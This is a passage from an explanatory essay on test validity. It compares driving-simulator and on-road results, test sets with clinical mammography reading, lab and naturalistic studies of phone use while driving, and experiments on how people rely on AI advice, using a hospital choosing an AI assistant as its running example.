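A missing cue can also distort comparisons between people. Reed and Green report that dialling disrupted drivers over 60 more than drivers in their twenties, both on the road and in the simulator. Klüver and colleagues add that, in the same study, lane-position variability differed by age only in the simulator, where older women did worst. The study included only six women, so that group must have been tiny, but the result matches the pattern in Daimler's fixed simulators. Fifty-one women drove those simulators, although the "older" drivers there were only about 55 and the "younger" ones about 46.

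Klüver and colleagues suggest that experienced drivers normally steer without much thought but have to steer deliberately in a simulator without motion. Deliberate steering would be harder to combine with another task, especially for older drivers. This fits Reed and Green's finding that all the groups drove similarly in the simulator when they had nothing else to do. It doesn't explain the difference between men and women, for which they consider experience with computers a possible reason. Neither study tested these explanations.

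Practice may be a cheaper remedy than adding motion. In two of the fixed simulators, lane keeping improved significantly between the first job and the last, so Klüver and colleagues suggest training people before measurements begin. Blana cites a similar conclusion by Caro in 1973 that the value of flight simulators used in training probably depends more on the training programme than on their realism.

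Some people also get simulator sickness, which includes nausea, disorientation and eye discomfort. On a standard questionnaire, Klüver and colleagues' participants scored an average of 6 after driving the real car and between 13 and 24 after the simulators. Those with worse symptoms kept a less steady gap to the car in front and took longer over each job, though their lane keeping was no worse. In a helicopter simulator, 67 percent of the pilots who reported sickness changed how they flew to avoid unpleasant manoeuvres. A researcher who did not ask about symptoms could mistake these changes for the pilots' normal flying.

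Sickness also affects who finishes the study. Researchers usually exclude people who stop early from the analysis. In 2010, Mullen and colleagues found that older drivers who quit because of sickness had driven better than those who finished, so the remaining sample made older drivers look worse than they were. Better equipment does not necessarily solve this problem, since Klüver and colleagues found no substantial difference in sickness between their moving and fixed simulators.

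### What counts as realism in a test with AI

A test of a human-AI team can be more or less realistic in its interface, its task, its participants and what the participants have to do with the AI's output. It can be realistic in one of these respects and very unrealistic in another.

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) describes how tests of medical AI can differ from real use. In a typical test, a clinician reads a case, sees the AI's prediction and then decides. In a hospital, the software might show the prediction only after the clinician has entered an order, when it is too late to be useful. A test that copied the screen perfectly would still miss this problem unless it also copied the timing.

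Tests also tend to limit clinicians to accepting or rejecting the AI's answer. On a ward, a wrong suggestion might still lead a doctor to order a useful test or see the patient again sooner. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore suggest, for example, that radiologists write their diagnosis in their own words, as they would for a real patient. Their position paper identifies plausible mismatches but does not measure how much each one changes the results.

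### Guessing the AI's answer or making a decision

Researchers who study AI explanations have often asked people to predict what the AI will answer. This is a proxy task, because real users have to make their own decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of task in experiments with online workers.

The workers saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI assessed whether fat made up at least a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's advice and an explanation. Each explanation was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients, and each person saw both kinds.

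| Result | Predicting the AI's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI with similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted the AI with similar meals more | 58% | 35% |
| Correct when the AI erred, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI erred, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

Preference and trust reversed between the two tasks. The proxy task results also did not indicate that the photographs would help people catch the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and found the same main results.

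The paper's proposed reason resembles the case of the driver who looks away. People have to study the AI's explanation to predict its answer, but when making a decision they can ignore the explanation and just accept the advice. In a further study, 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, which should also make them pay attention. Eight preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task. This is weak support for the proposed reason, since chance alone would often produce a split that uneven.

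The more realistic task did not always lead to the better design. A designer who relied on people's preferences in the decision task would have chosen the ingredient lists, which left people worse at catching errors. Preferences in the proxy task would have led to the better choice, but only by luck. To choose well, the designer needed both the decision task and a measure of accuracy. The decision task was itself an online exercise about photographs of food. The study therefore compares two controlled tests and cannot show which one predicts real use.

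### Crowd workers and professionals

Most experiments on reliance use people who do not do the task at work. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, or taking the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay. Seven used a simulated AI, and 45 percent set tasks that did not match the participants' expertise. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of participants who decided on college admissions but had no such role in real life.

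Lay people's behaviour can still predict how professionals will behave. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians decided whether to give 60 fictitious patients a fictitious drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whatever their label.

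The 105 physicians gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both. On average, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they saw little of how such patients did without it. In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, but another 118 physicians still rated it at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others. An earlier study by Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in anonymous internet users.

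However, the task gave the physicians no chance to use their knowledge. Vinas and colleagues point out that no participant had experience with the disease or the drug, so following the AI's label may have been sensible. They also warn against applying the results directly to real clinical decisions.

Expertise matters more when the task uses it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, wrong advice misled medical students most and physicians with at least 11 years of experience least. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*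 (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues compared lay people with primary care physicians on skin diagnoses and found that experienced physicians resisted incorrect advice better. If the hospital tested its assistant on lay people or students, it would probably overestimate how often wrong advice misleads its senior doctors, but it couldn't assume they are immune.

There is no standard correction for estimating an expert's result from a novice's. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* lists nine studies in which AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally. Non-experts gained more in six others, and experts gained more in two.

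Experts' attitudes toward AI vary too. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) describes experts as tending to dismiss an AI's advice. But in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study of 20 professionals doing data science, seven of the eight people classed as experts were also classed as trusting AI with such work. These numbers are too small to assume that either pattern would hold in another workplace.

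### The case for simple tests

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from unreliable results rather than differences in realism. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (2025), Jason Collins, who works on using AI to improve financial decisions, draws on hundreds of papers to criticise the field for weak theory, samples too small to detect the effects being studied, and few analysis plans made public before the data came in. Fewer than 10 percent of the papers had openly available data. These are Collins's impressions, not a systematic count, and there are exceptions, such as the physician experiments by Vinas and colleagues, which had public plans. But if repeating an experiment would not reproduce its result, making the setting more realistic will not solve that problem.

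Realism can worsen the problem of small samples. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) recruited 30 lay people per condition for one task but only 20 doctors per condition for a diagnosis task, because fewer doctors were available. It also discarded doctors who scored close to chance, in case they had lied about their profession. If individual results vary equally, a test with 30 doctors gives a confidence interval about three times as wide as a test with 300 crowd workers. A hospital choosing between two similar assistants may learn more from the larger test if the task does not depend on medical knowledge.

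A simple test can also predict well if it keeps the parts of the task that affect what is being measured. In *Validation of the Static Load Test for Event Detection During Hands-Free Conversation*, Young, Angell and colleagues studied how much phone calls slow drivers' reactions. In the laboratory, people watched a video of a road, used a steering wheel to keep a marker in the lane, and pressed a pedal whenever a red light came on. While doing this, they answered hands-free calls and replied to questions asked in a neutral or angry voice. Sixteen people then did the same on a real highway, with lights mounted on the car.

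The researchers divided the sessions into 18 combinations of activity and light position. Average reaction times in the laboratory and on the road had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The times themselves were also close, with 750 milliseconds in the laboratory corresponding to about 714 on the road by the study's formula. Without the slow reactions during button presses, the correlation fell to 0.71.

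This is a good result for such cheap equipment, but some of the agreement arose because the road test copied the laboratory's lights and calls. Responding to a light on the bonnet also differs from responding to a child stepping into the road. Using an earlier version of this simple test and a larger set of tasks, Young and colleagues found no significant correlation for detecting events, although measures such as the time drivers spent looking away from the road still matched well.

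The hospital should therefore decide what it wants to predict before paying for a more realistic test. To find out whether its doctors catch the AI's mistakes, it needs to test those doctors on cases where their knowledge is useful and let them ignore the AI's explanation. Plain text on a laptop might be enough for this. Measuring how much time the assistant saves requires the real record system, because copying information between two programs could take longer than reading the AI's advice.

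## Predicting individuals as well as group averages

If the hospital buys the assistant, it may also have to decide which doctors can use it without supervision. That decision needs criterion validity, because each doctor's test score has to predict the same doctor's later results. A test can have absolute validity, with the same average in the test and in reality, and no criterion validity at all. Here are five invented drivers:

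| Driver | Errors in the simulator | Errors on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 6 |
| E | 10 | 8 |
| Average | 6 | 6 |

The two columns have the same average and the same spread, but the correlation between them is zero. A licensing authority that allowed at most five errors in the simulator would pass driver A, who performs worst on the road, and fail driver C, who should pass.

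Researchers could still use the same simulator to compare conditions very well. If a warning device removed one error from every driver in both settings, they would measure its effect correctly. The statistical model behind absolute and relative validity treats differences between people as part of the error term, and neither kind of validity depends on that term.

### Thirty drivers, two simulators and a road test

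A study of real drivers came close to this pattern. In Groeger and Murphy's *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, 30 experienced drivers in Ireland each completed three drives of about half an hour, one in a simulator built around a full-size car, one at a desktop simulator running the same software, and one on real roads. The simulated drives included seven tasks, such as following a car, taking curves and reacting to a pedestrian who stepped into the road. On the road, an experienced assessor in the car recorded serious and dangerous faults by the rules of the Irish driving test.

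The two simulators gave similar averages on most measures, and individual drivers' overall scores on the two had a correlation of 0.63. But the correlation between overall scores and faults on the road was only 0.05 for the desktop simulator and 0.11 for the full-size one. Eleven drivers committed a dangerous fault, which would have failed them in the real driving test, yet drivers who would have failed did not do significantly worse on any simulator task.

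One possible reason is that the tests measured different things. The assessor marked mirror use, signalling and overtaking, while the simulators recorded reaction times, speed and lane position. Driving may also not be a single skill. Within each simulator, only three of the 21 correlations between tasks were statistically significant, and on the road, drivers who made many faults of one type did not reliably make many of another. If diagnosis with an AI is similar, a doctor's marks on a few vignettes may not predict how well that doctor handles other kinds of case.

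The sample was also small. With 30 drivers, the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.11 runs from about −0.26 to 0.45, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

### How unreliable scores weaken a correlation

Noise can also hide a real relationship, because a driver's score on one day depends partly on traffic, tiredness and luck. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. Researchers can estimate it by giving the same people the test twice and correlating the two sets of scores.

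A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the noise in one setting is independent of the noise in the other, it does not change the covariance on average, but it makes both standard deviations larger. The correlation therefore shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the later measure)

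The true correlation between a test and a later measure is the one researchers would find if they could measure both without noise. If the true correlation is 0.6, the test has a reliability of 0.5 and the later measure has a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation would be about 0.35 (0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.7)). A weak observed correlation therefore does not by itself prove that the test is invalid.

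Noise probably does not explain the Irish result, however. Groeger and Murphy report that the categories of road fault went together with a consistency of 0.74, which is one estimate of their reliability. The correlation of 0.63 between the simulators is a rough estimate of the reliability of the simulator scores. With these reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.6 would have appeared as about 0.41. The observed correlation of 0.11 implies a true correlation of only 0.16.

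Nobody took the road test twice, so its reliability may have been lower than 0.74. Groeger and Murphy also give figures above 0.9 for the assessor's consistency, but these compare averages over groups of drivers, so they do not show that the same driver would get the same score on another day.

Correcting for noise helps a researcher judge whether a test measures the right thing, but the hospital has only the noisy test score when it judges one doctor. Noise in the later measure matters less, because the hospital cares about how well the doctor really works. In the example, the test score would correlate with real performance at 0.6 × √0.5, or about 0.42. Using four times as many similar cases would raise the test's reliability from 0.5 to about 0.8 and the correlation to about 0.54. Six vignettes per physician may be enough to estimate the average of 70 physicians, but six is a small number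 for judging one.

### Older drivers

Drivers are easier to rank when they differ a lot. Aksan, Hacker and colleagues (2016), in *Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance*, compared younger drivers, with an average age of 35, and older ones, with an average age of 77. The drivers used a simulator up to four times. Sixty-two of them also drove for 45 minutes in real traffic, while an instructor who did not know their simulator results counted their safety errors. Overall simulator scores had a correlation of 0.44 with total errors on the road, or 0.52 without one unusual driver.

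Scores for particular skills matched less well. The correlations were 0.36 for changing lanes and 0.37 for keeping in lane, while those for speed control, stopping and turning were weaker and not significant. Older drivers controlled their speed worse than younger ones in both settings, yet individual drivers' speed-control scores had a correlation of only 0.16. Simulator results would have correctly predicted the difference between the age groups, but would have been of little use for identifying which drivers had trouble controlling their speed.

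Part of the overall correlation of 0.44 reflects age, because the older drivers did worse in both settings. The published averages suggest that age alone would produce a correlation of roughly 0.2. The simulator probably predicted differences between drivers of the same age less well. This result is still clearly better than the Irish one. The drivers in Ireland had an average age of about 25, so they may have differed less in ability, and they drove each simulator only once.

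Simulator scores can also reflect abilities that matter little on the road. Strohbeck-Kühner, Mager and colleagues (2021), in *Driving errors, estimated performance and individual characteristics under simulated and real road*, tested 41 healthy people in both settings. Their model explained 58 percent of the variance, but only when it included personal factors such as education and driving history. Time in education significantly affected driving in the simulator but not on the road. A test of doctors working with an AI might similarly favour those who are good at computer-based exams.

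### From simulator scores to crashes

An instructor's marks measure safety only indirectly, so some researchers have compared simulator scores with later crashes. *Simulator driving performance predicts accident reports five years later* (2010) followed 114 older adults who had driven a fairly basic simulator. Over the next five years, those who had driven it badly were significantly more likely to have an accident that was at least partly their fault. But the same simulator results had not predicted the accidents drivers reported for the three years before the test. The simulator may have revealed a decline that had not yet caused accidents, but accidents are rare enough that chance could also explain the difference.

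A far larger study in Ohio, *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash* (2023), linked police crash records to the virtual driving assessment results of 16,914 new drivers under 25, who had taken the assessment on the day they passed their road test. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *virtual driving assessment predicts risk crashing newly licensed teen drivers*, those who drove best in the assessment had a crash risk 10 percent below the average for new drivers, while those with major issues and dangerous behaviour had a risk 11 percent above it. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and socio-economic status. One of the paper's authors has an ownership interest in the company that provides the assessment.

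This is good evidence that the assessment measures something relevant to crashes, but the differences are small. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* reports about 158 first-year crashes per 1,000 drivers licensed at 17. Applying the percentages to that rate gives about 142 in the best group and 176 in the worst, so more than 800 of every 1,000 drivers in the worst group would have no crash that year. Age at licensing made a larger difference, with about 130 crashes per 1,000 drivers licensed at 16 and 180 per 1,000 licensed at 18.

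Ohio could reasonably use the assessment to offer extra training, but if it refused licences to the worst group, most of the people it refused would not have crashed in their first year. The assessment might predict better among all applicants, because the study included only those who had passed the road test, which had probably excluded the weakest drivers.

### Radiologists' test scores and their clinical work

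Radiologists who read mammograms (breast X-rays) sometimes take tests made up of old images. In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance*, Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) gave each of 83 American radiologists one of four sets of 109 mammograms. Forty-eight of them later read a fifth set. On average, test results closely matched results in clinical practice. The radiologists caught 72 to 83 percent of the cancers, depending on the set. The radiologists who first read the same images in clinics, mostly different people, had caught 73 to 83 percent.

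The test was much worse at ranking individuals. Across all the sets, the correlation between radiologists' ranks for catching cancers in the test and in clinical work was 0.15, and its confidence interval included zero. Some of this weakness must come from the small number of cancers in the clinical records, which averaged 26 per radiologist in the main comparison. If a radiologist catches 87 percent of cancers in the long run, the rate measured over 26 cancers would have a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Workshop Summary*, Miglioretti recommended combining several years of data and taking confidence intervals into account.

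The correlation also depended on the choice of images. It was 0.46 in the sets with 15 cancers, a third of them hard to see, and close to zero in the sets with 30 cancers. Miglioretti and colleagues point out that obvious cancers do not help separate good readers from weak ones, but they have no clear explanation for why fewer cancers should help. The 0.46 is the highest of several subgroup results, so it may be partly due to chance.

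In *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) had ten expert readers in Australia each reread about 200 mammograms that they had reported on in the clinic. When the readers could see the patient's earlier images, as in normal practice, their new decisions agreed with their old ones at 0.72 to 0.73 on a scale called Kendall's W. Five other experts read one set twice in identical conditions, and the agreement between their first and second readings was only 0.77. A test therefore couldn't be expected to match clinical reports much better than this.

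With two readings, a W of 0.5 means no relationship, so these figures suggest more agreement than there is. A W of 0.72 corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.44, and 0.77 to about 0.54. Soh and colleagues also compared decisions about images, not the ranking of readers. Their results show that experts judge the same image fairly similarly in a test and in the clinic, but the test could still rank the experts inaccurately.

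### Certifying a person to work with an AI

Suppose the hospital's test predicted doctors' later performance with the AI at a correlation of 0.44, like the simulator that Aksan and colleagues used. The hospital tests 100 doctors and bars the 25 lowest scorers from using the AI unsupervised. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 11 of those 25 would be among the weakest quarter in later work, compared with about 6 if the hospital chose at random. The hospital would wrongly bar the other 14 and pass 14 doctors who belong in the weakest quarter.

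The test would therefore be more useful for deciding who needs a closer look. *Guiding Framework for Driver Assessment Using Driving Simulators* (Campos, Bédard and colleagues, 2017) reports an expert consensus that even advanced simulators were not good enough to settle licensing decisions. It suggests sorting drivers into pass, fail and indeterminate, which would reduce the number who need an expensive road test. A hospital could similarly have a senior colleague observe doctors with middling scores as they work with the AI. It would still need evidence for where to set the two cut-offs.

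Certification also assumes that a person's skill at working with an AI is fairly stable. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) studied 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. The ability to work well with the AI was statistically distinct from the ability to solve problems alone, so a doctor's record without AI can't replace a test with it. People who were better at inferring what others know did better with the AI, but not on their own. However, this perspective-taking also varied from moment to moment, which affected the quality of the AI's answers. A person could therefore do unusually well or badly in a single test session.

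AI assistance may also make people harder to rank. Riedl and Weidmann found that people with lower ability gained the most from it. If the AI narrows the real differences between doctors while the noise stays the same, their scores become less reliable.

*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Among 249 people, scores for leading AI agents had a correlation of 0.81 with scores for leading groups of humans, or 0.69 after controlling for what the paper calls hard skills. Both figures are corrected for unreliability, so a person's actual score would predict less well. The study also predicted how well people lead other people, not how well they later work with AI.

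In *Principal Trait Analysis*, Ikram, Du and colleagues (2026) used language models to identify users' habits, such as giving the AI narrowly defined tasks, in conversation logs from real work with AI. The models also scored each session for each habit. The logs came from 171 students on a university course and from professional programmers. Most habits stayed fairly steady across the students' assignments and the programmers' successive sessions.

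The link between habits and results was less consistent. Among students in autumn 2024, ten habits explained an extra 13.6 percent of the variance in exam scores beyond earlier marks. In spring 2025 they explained an extra 5.5 percent, which was not statistically significant. A model from one semester usually predicted scores in the other worse than earlier marks alone did. Exams also measure what students learned, which is different from how well they work with an AI. Among the programmers, past success and ten habits together explained less than 10 percent of the variance in how well a session went.

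The scoring may be part of the problem. When two human evaluators rated the same ten student sessions, their ratings correlated at 0.62, and the language model's ratings agreed less well with theirs than theirs did with each other. Ikram and colleagues advise against using these habits to grade students or evaluate employees without further validation.

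## What people can do and what they choose to do

Even if the hospital could measure each doctor's skill with the assistant perfectly, it would not know when the doctors would use the assistant. Most controlled tests measure performance, or how well people do a task when told to. Results in real use also depend on whether, when and how people choose to do the task.

Suppose an AI assistant raises doctors' accuracy from 90 to 95 percent in routine cases, which make up 80 percent of the work, and from 40 to 70 percent in hard ones. A trial in which doctors must consult it every time will show an average gain of 10 points (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30). If doctors on the wards use it only for hard cases, accuracy rises by 30 points in those cases but only 6 points overall. If they have time to use it only in routine cases, overall accuracy rises by 4 points. Either way, the trial would have measured the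 doctors' performance correctly, but its result would overestimate the gain on the wards.

Research on phone use while driving has produced conflicting results for decades. In experiments, people drive worse when told to hold phone conversations, but most studies that film drivers making calls by choice find little or no added risk. *Mobile phone distraction* (2018), an Australian conference paper, called this mismatch a major controversy among distraction researchers.

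### Calls on an experimenter's instructions

In a simulator experiment, the experimenter decides when a conversation starts and how hard it is. *Protective or Not?* (Carsten and Merat, 2015) reviews such experiments and reports that even hands-free conversation consistently made people drive worse, though not on every measure. Parkes and colleagues found that drivers noticed fewer road signs when they adjusted the radio, talked to a passenger or talked on a hands-free phone, and did worst on the phone. But conversation made them hold their lane more steadily. Medeiros-Ward and colleagues found that a number task improved lane keeping on an easy drive and worsened it in gusts of wind. Their explanation was that lane keeping is largely automatic and needs conscious attention only when it becomes difficult.

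Some drivers in simulators tried to compensate for being distracted. Horrey and Simons had people do repeated subtractions while driving. The drivers left a longer gap behind the car in front when following it, but they left no extra room when overtaking and tended to pull in closer.

Texting had much larger effects. Reed and Robbins found that it nearly doubled lane-position variability in bends and made drivers leave their lane 10.5 times as often.

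Researchers have also assigned these tasks on real roads. In one experiment that Carsten and Merat describe, Patten and colleagues had professional drivers hold phone conversations on a motorway. When the conversation involved memory and mental arithmetic, the drivers took 45 percent longer to react to signals at the edge of their view. Harbluk and colleagues asked 21 people driving through a Canadian city to add numbers over a hands-free phone. When the numbers had two digits, the drivers looked less at mirrors, traffic lights and the area to the right of junctions, and braked hard more often. Two drivers stopped checking their mirrors and instruments altogether. In a third experiment, drivers did a spoken memory task. At one zebra crossing, the task raised the share of encounters with pedestrians that went wrong from 25 to 53 percent. At another crossing, the share did not rise, but the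 problems became more severe.

Adding two-digit numbers may have been harder than an ordinary phone conversation. The drivers also couldn't easily put off a sum until after the junction.

### Calls that drivers chose to make

To estimate the effect of ordinary calls, researchers have looked at what drivers were doing before real crashes. *Association Between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions* (Redelmeier and Tibshirani, 1997) studied 699 drivers who owned mobile phones and had crashed, causing substantial damage but no injuries. It used billing records to compare each driver's phone use in the ten minutes before the crash with their use at other times, such as the same ten minutes on the previous day.

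This is a case-crossover design, which compares each driver with themselves, so lasting differences between people, such as skill or recklessness, cancel out. In its simplest form, the odds ratio is the number of drivers who were on the phone before the crash but not in the earlier period, divided by the number who were on the phone only in the earlier period. Drivers who were on the phone both times, or neither time, do not affect it.

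Redelmeier and Tibshirani estimated that being on a call made a crash about 4.3 times as likely. In 2005, McEvoy and colleagues used a similar method with drivers who had gone to hospital after crashes in Perth, Australia. They found odds ratios of 4.1 overall, 4.9 for hand-held phones and 3.8 for hands-free ones.

Naturalistic studies use video instead of billing records. Owens, Dingus and colleagues (2018), in *Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving*, used recordings from the second Strategic Highway Research Program. They compared the six seconds before each of 566 crashes with up to four six-second stretches of ordinary driving by the same person in the previous three months. The ordinary stretches matched the crash on time of day, speed, weather, light, type of area and traffic. The table gives some of their results.

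| Phone use and comparison | Crashes with that phone use | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-held talking, against no visible distraction | 21 | 1.16 | 0.50–2.70 |
| The same, moderate and severe crashes only | 5 | 1.05 | 0.16–6.75 |
| The same, cars leaving the road only | 15 | 1.83 | 0.60–5.61 |
| Hand-held talking, against all other driving | 21 | 0.87 | 0.51–1.47 |
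| Texting, against no visible distraction | 42 | 2.22 | 1.07–4.63 |
| Texting, against all other driving | 42 | 2.18 | 1.41–3.36 |

The main estimate for talking is close to 1, but its interval runs from half to nearly three times the normal risk. For the more serious crashes, the results rule out almost nothing. Hands-free talking had a statistically significant odds ratio of 0.09 compared with all other driving, but it appeared in only two crashes, and Owens and colleagues rightly warn readers to treat this result with great caution.

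The evidence against texting is stronger than the evidence against talking, although in the main comparison the interval for texting starts just above 1 and overlaps heavily with the interval for talking. The two activities differ more clearly when each is compared with all other driving. But that category includes people who are eating or texting, so the comparison shows only whether talking is worse than whatever drivers would otherwise be doing.

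Four earlier naturalistic studies, led by Olson, Hickman, Fitch and Victor, counted safety-critical events, which are mostly near-crashes and minor collisions. *The Impact of Hand-Held and Hands-Free Cell Phone Use on Driving Performance* (Fitch and colleagues, 2013) combined video with phone records to identify more reliably when a driver was on a call. Carsten and Merat list the odds ratios from all four studies, without confidence intervals. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

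| Study | Hand-held talking | Hands-free talking | Texting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson, trucks | 1.04 | 0.44* | 23.24* |
| Hickman, trucks and buses | 0.89 | 0.65* | not given |
| Fitch, cars | 0.99 | 0.73 and 0.71 (two types of device) | 1.73* |
| Victor, cars | 0.1* (both kinds of talking together) | 0.1* (both kinds of talking together) | 5.6* |

All the estimates for texting are above 1, but they range from under 2 to over 23. None of these studies found that talking significantly raised the risk, and three found some kind of talking safer than driving without it.

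By contrast, a 2016 naturalistic study by Dingus and colleagues, which used the same highway programme as Owens and colleagues, found an odds ratio of 2.2 for hand-held talking. They compared talking with "model driving", which excluded drowsy and impaired drivers as well as distracted ones, and did not adjust for other differences between the situations. The choice of comparison can therefore roughly double the estimate.

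### Explanations for the disagreement

The phone-record studies may have exaggerated the risk. In 2012, Young pointed out that they assumed people had been driving throughout the earlier period. If someone had driven for only part of it, they had less time to make a call at the wheel, so calls would seem unusually common before crashes. Young used GPS records from the Seattle area to estimate how consistently people drive at the same times, and cut the Perth estimate from 4.1 to 1.1. Kidd and McCartt, one of whom had worked on the Perth study, replied that both phone-record studies had allowed for drivers' faulty memories. They also objected that GPS traces of cars do not show what people remember.

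The recordings used by Owens and colleagues suggest that the earlier period is a real problem, because the same driver was on the road within ten minutes of the same time the day before in only 84 of 900 crashes. Researchers who used phone records knew that people might not have been driving then and asked them about it, but had to trust the answers. The video comparison with the previous day is too small to replace theirs. Its published figures imply that four drivers were talking on a hand-held phone only before the crash and four only on the day before, so the odds ratio was 1.00, with an interval from 0.25 to 4.00.

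Billing records also cannot separate talking from picking up the phone and dialling. Dingus and colleagues found odds ratios of 4.8 for reaching for a phone and 12.2 for dialling. Some of the fourfold risk in the phone-record studies might come from the few seconds drivers spend reaching and dialling.

Another possibility is self-regulation, in which drivers choose easy moments for calls and drive more carefully during them. Some evidence suggests that drivers adjust distracting activities to the traffic. Issues in Science and Technology's *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* reports that people operating a car radio look at it for 20 percent less time in heavy traffic than in light traffic. In the study by Fitch and colleagues, people made 28 percent of their calls but sent or received only 10 percent of their text messages while driving, perhaps because they held back from the more dangerous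 activity.

But drivers don't always judge the moment well. Owens and colleagues combined texting, dialling, browsing and reaching for the phone into one category, which had an odds ratio of 2.46 in free-flowing traffic and 1.34 in heavier traffic. They suggest that drivers let their attention wander further when the road looks clear. The difference is uncertain, since the interval for heavier traffic runs from 0.59 to 3.02.

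Matching partly tests for self-regulation. If people usually make calls in easy conditions, an unmatched comparison will make calls look too safe, and comparing similar conditions should raise the odds ratio. Klauer and colleagues tried both methods on an earlier set of recordings and found that matching lowered the odds ratio, from 3.1 to 2.1 for complex distracting tasks and from 2.1 to 1.3 for moderately complex ones. They attributed the drop to matching also controlling for the driver. People who do distracting things at the wheel are probably riskier drivers anyway, and this seems to have outweighed any benefit from choosing good moments.

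Matching cannot remove all self-regulation, though. Two stretches of road with similar traffic may differ in whether a junction is coming up, and a driver can stop talking for the few seconds it takes to cross it. Matching drivers by speed may also hide some of the benefit of self-regulation, because it leaves out any safety people gain by slowing down to talk.

Talking could also make some drivers safer by keeping them awake. This explanation suits long-distance truck drivers, but Victor and colleagues rejected it for their own study because their car drivers were rarely drowsy. They considered two other explanations, that people on the phone tend to stare straight ahead, which could help them notice the car in front braking, and that they are less likely to be texting. The results of Owens and colleagues fit the texting explanation, since the odds ratio for talking was lower against all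 other driving than against undistracted driving, but neither result was significant.

Carsten and Merat doubt that talking on the phone protects drivers overall. They accept that self-regulation could make calls less risky than experiments suggest, but not that it could make them ten times safer than not calling, as Victor's figure implies. They argue that the naturalistic studies mainly captured events ahead of the car, because their radar and cameras pointed forward. Staring ahead helps a driver with those events, but not with noticing a cyclist or a car coming from the side, and 61 percent of injury accidents in Great Britain in 2013 happened at junctions.

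Some of this criticism does not apply to the later study by Owens and colleagues, which used only actual crashes and included many types. The odds ratio for talking was still near 1. But the study was too small to analyse junction crashes separately, and only 84 of its 566 crashes were severe. It could easily have missed the harm that Carsten and Merat suspect.

### The effect of assigning the call

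Olson and colleagues suggested in their report that controlled studies may not capture drivers' choices and their sense of risk. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which ran several of the naturalistic studies, publicised the report in a 2009 press release stressing that simulators are not actual driving. This encouraged a less precise description of the dispute, which is often presented as one between simulators and real driving.

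The studies differ in two ways, because simulator studies usually use both an artificial road and assigned calls. On-road experiments can separate these two differences.

| | Experimenter assigns the conversation | Driver chooses the call |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Worse driving | No example in Carsten and Merat's review |
| Real road | Worse driving | About four times the crash risk in phone records, little or no added risk in most naturalistic studies |

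Assigned conversations made drivers on real roads react more slowly and miss more of what was around them, much as they did in simulators. If the artificial road had caused the disagreement between simulators and naturalistic studies, these conversations should have done much less harm on real roads. In the experiment by Young, Angell and colleagues, reaction times during the same calls and other tasks also matched closely in the laboratory and on the highway. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from assigning the call.

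This inference is plausible but not conclusive. Researchers who moved from assigned to chosen calls also changed what they measured, from reactions and glances to crashes and near-crashes. A driver who reacts 45 percent more slowly will crash only if something requires a quick reaction. The phone-record studies are harder to reconcile with this inference, because their drivers chose their own calls on real roads and still seemed to run four times the risk. Choice can explain the whole gap only if those studies were badly biased.

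Letting people in a simulator decide when to phone would test the idea more directly. If they drove about as well as people who were not phoning, then being told when to phone probably caused the worse driving in the earlier experiments. Until someone runs that experiment, the simulator results are good evidence that conversation takes attention away from driving, but poor evidence of how many crashes ordinary conversations cause.

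### Drivers who adapt to better brakes

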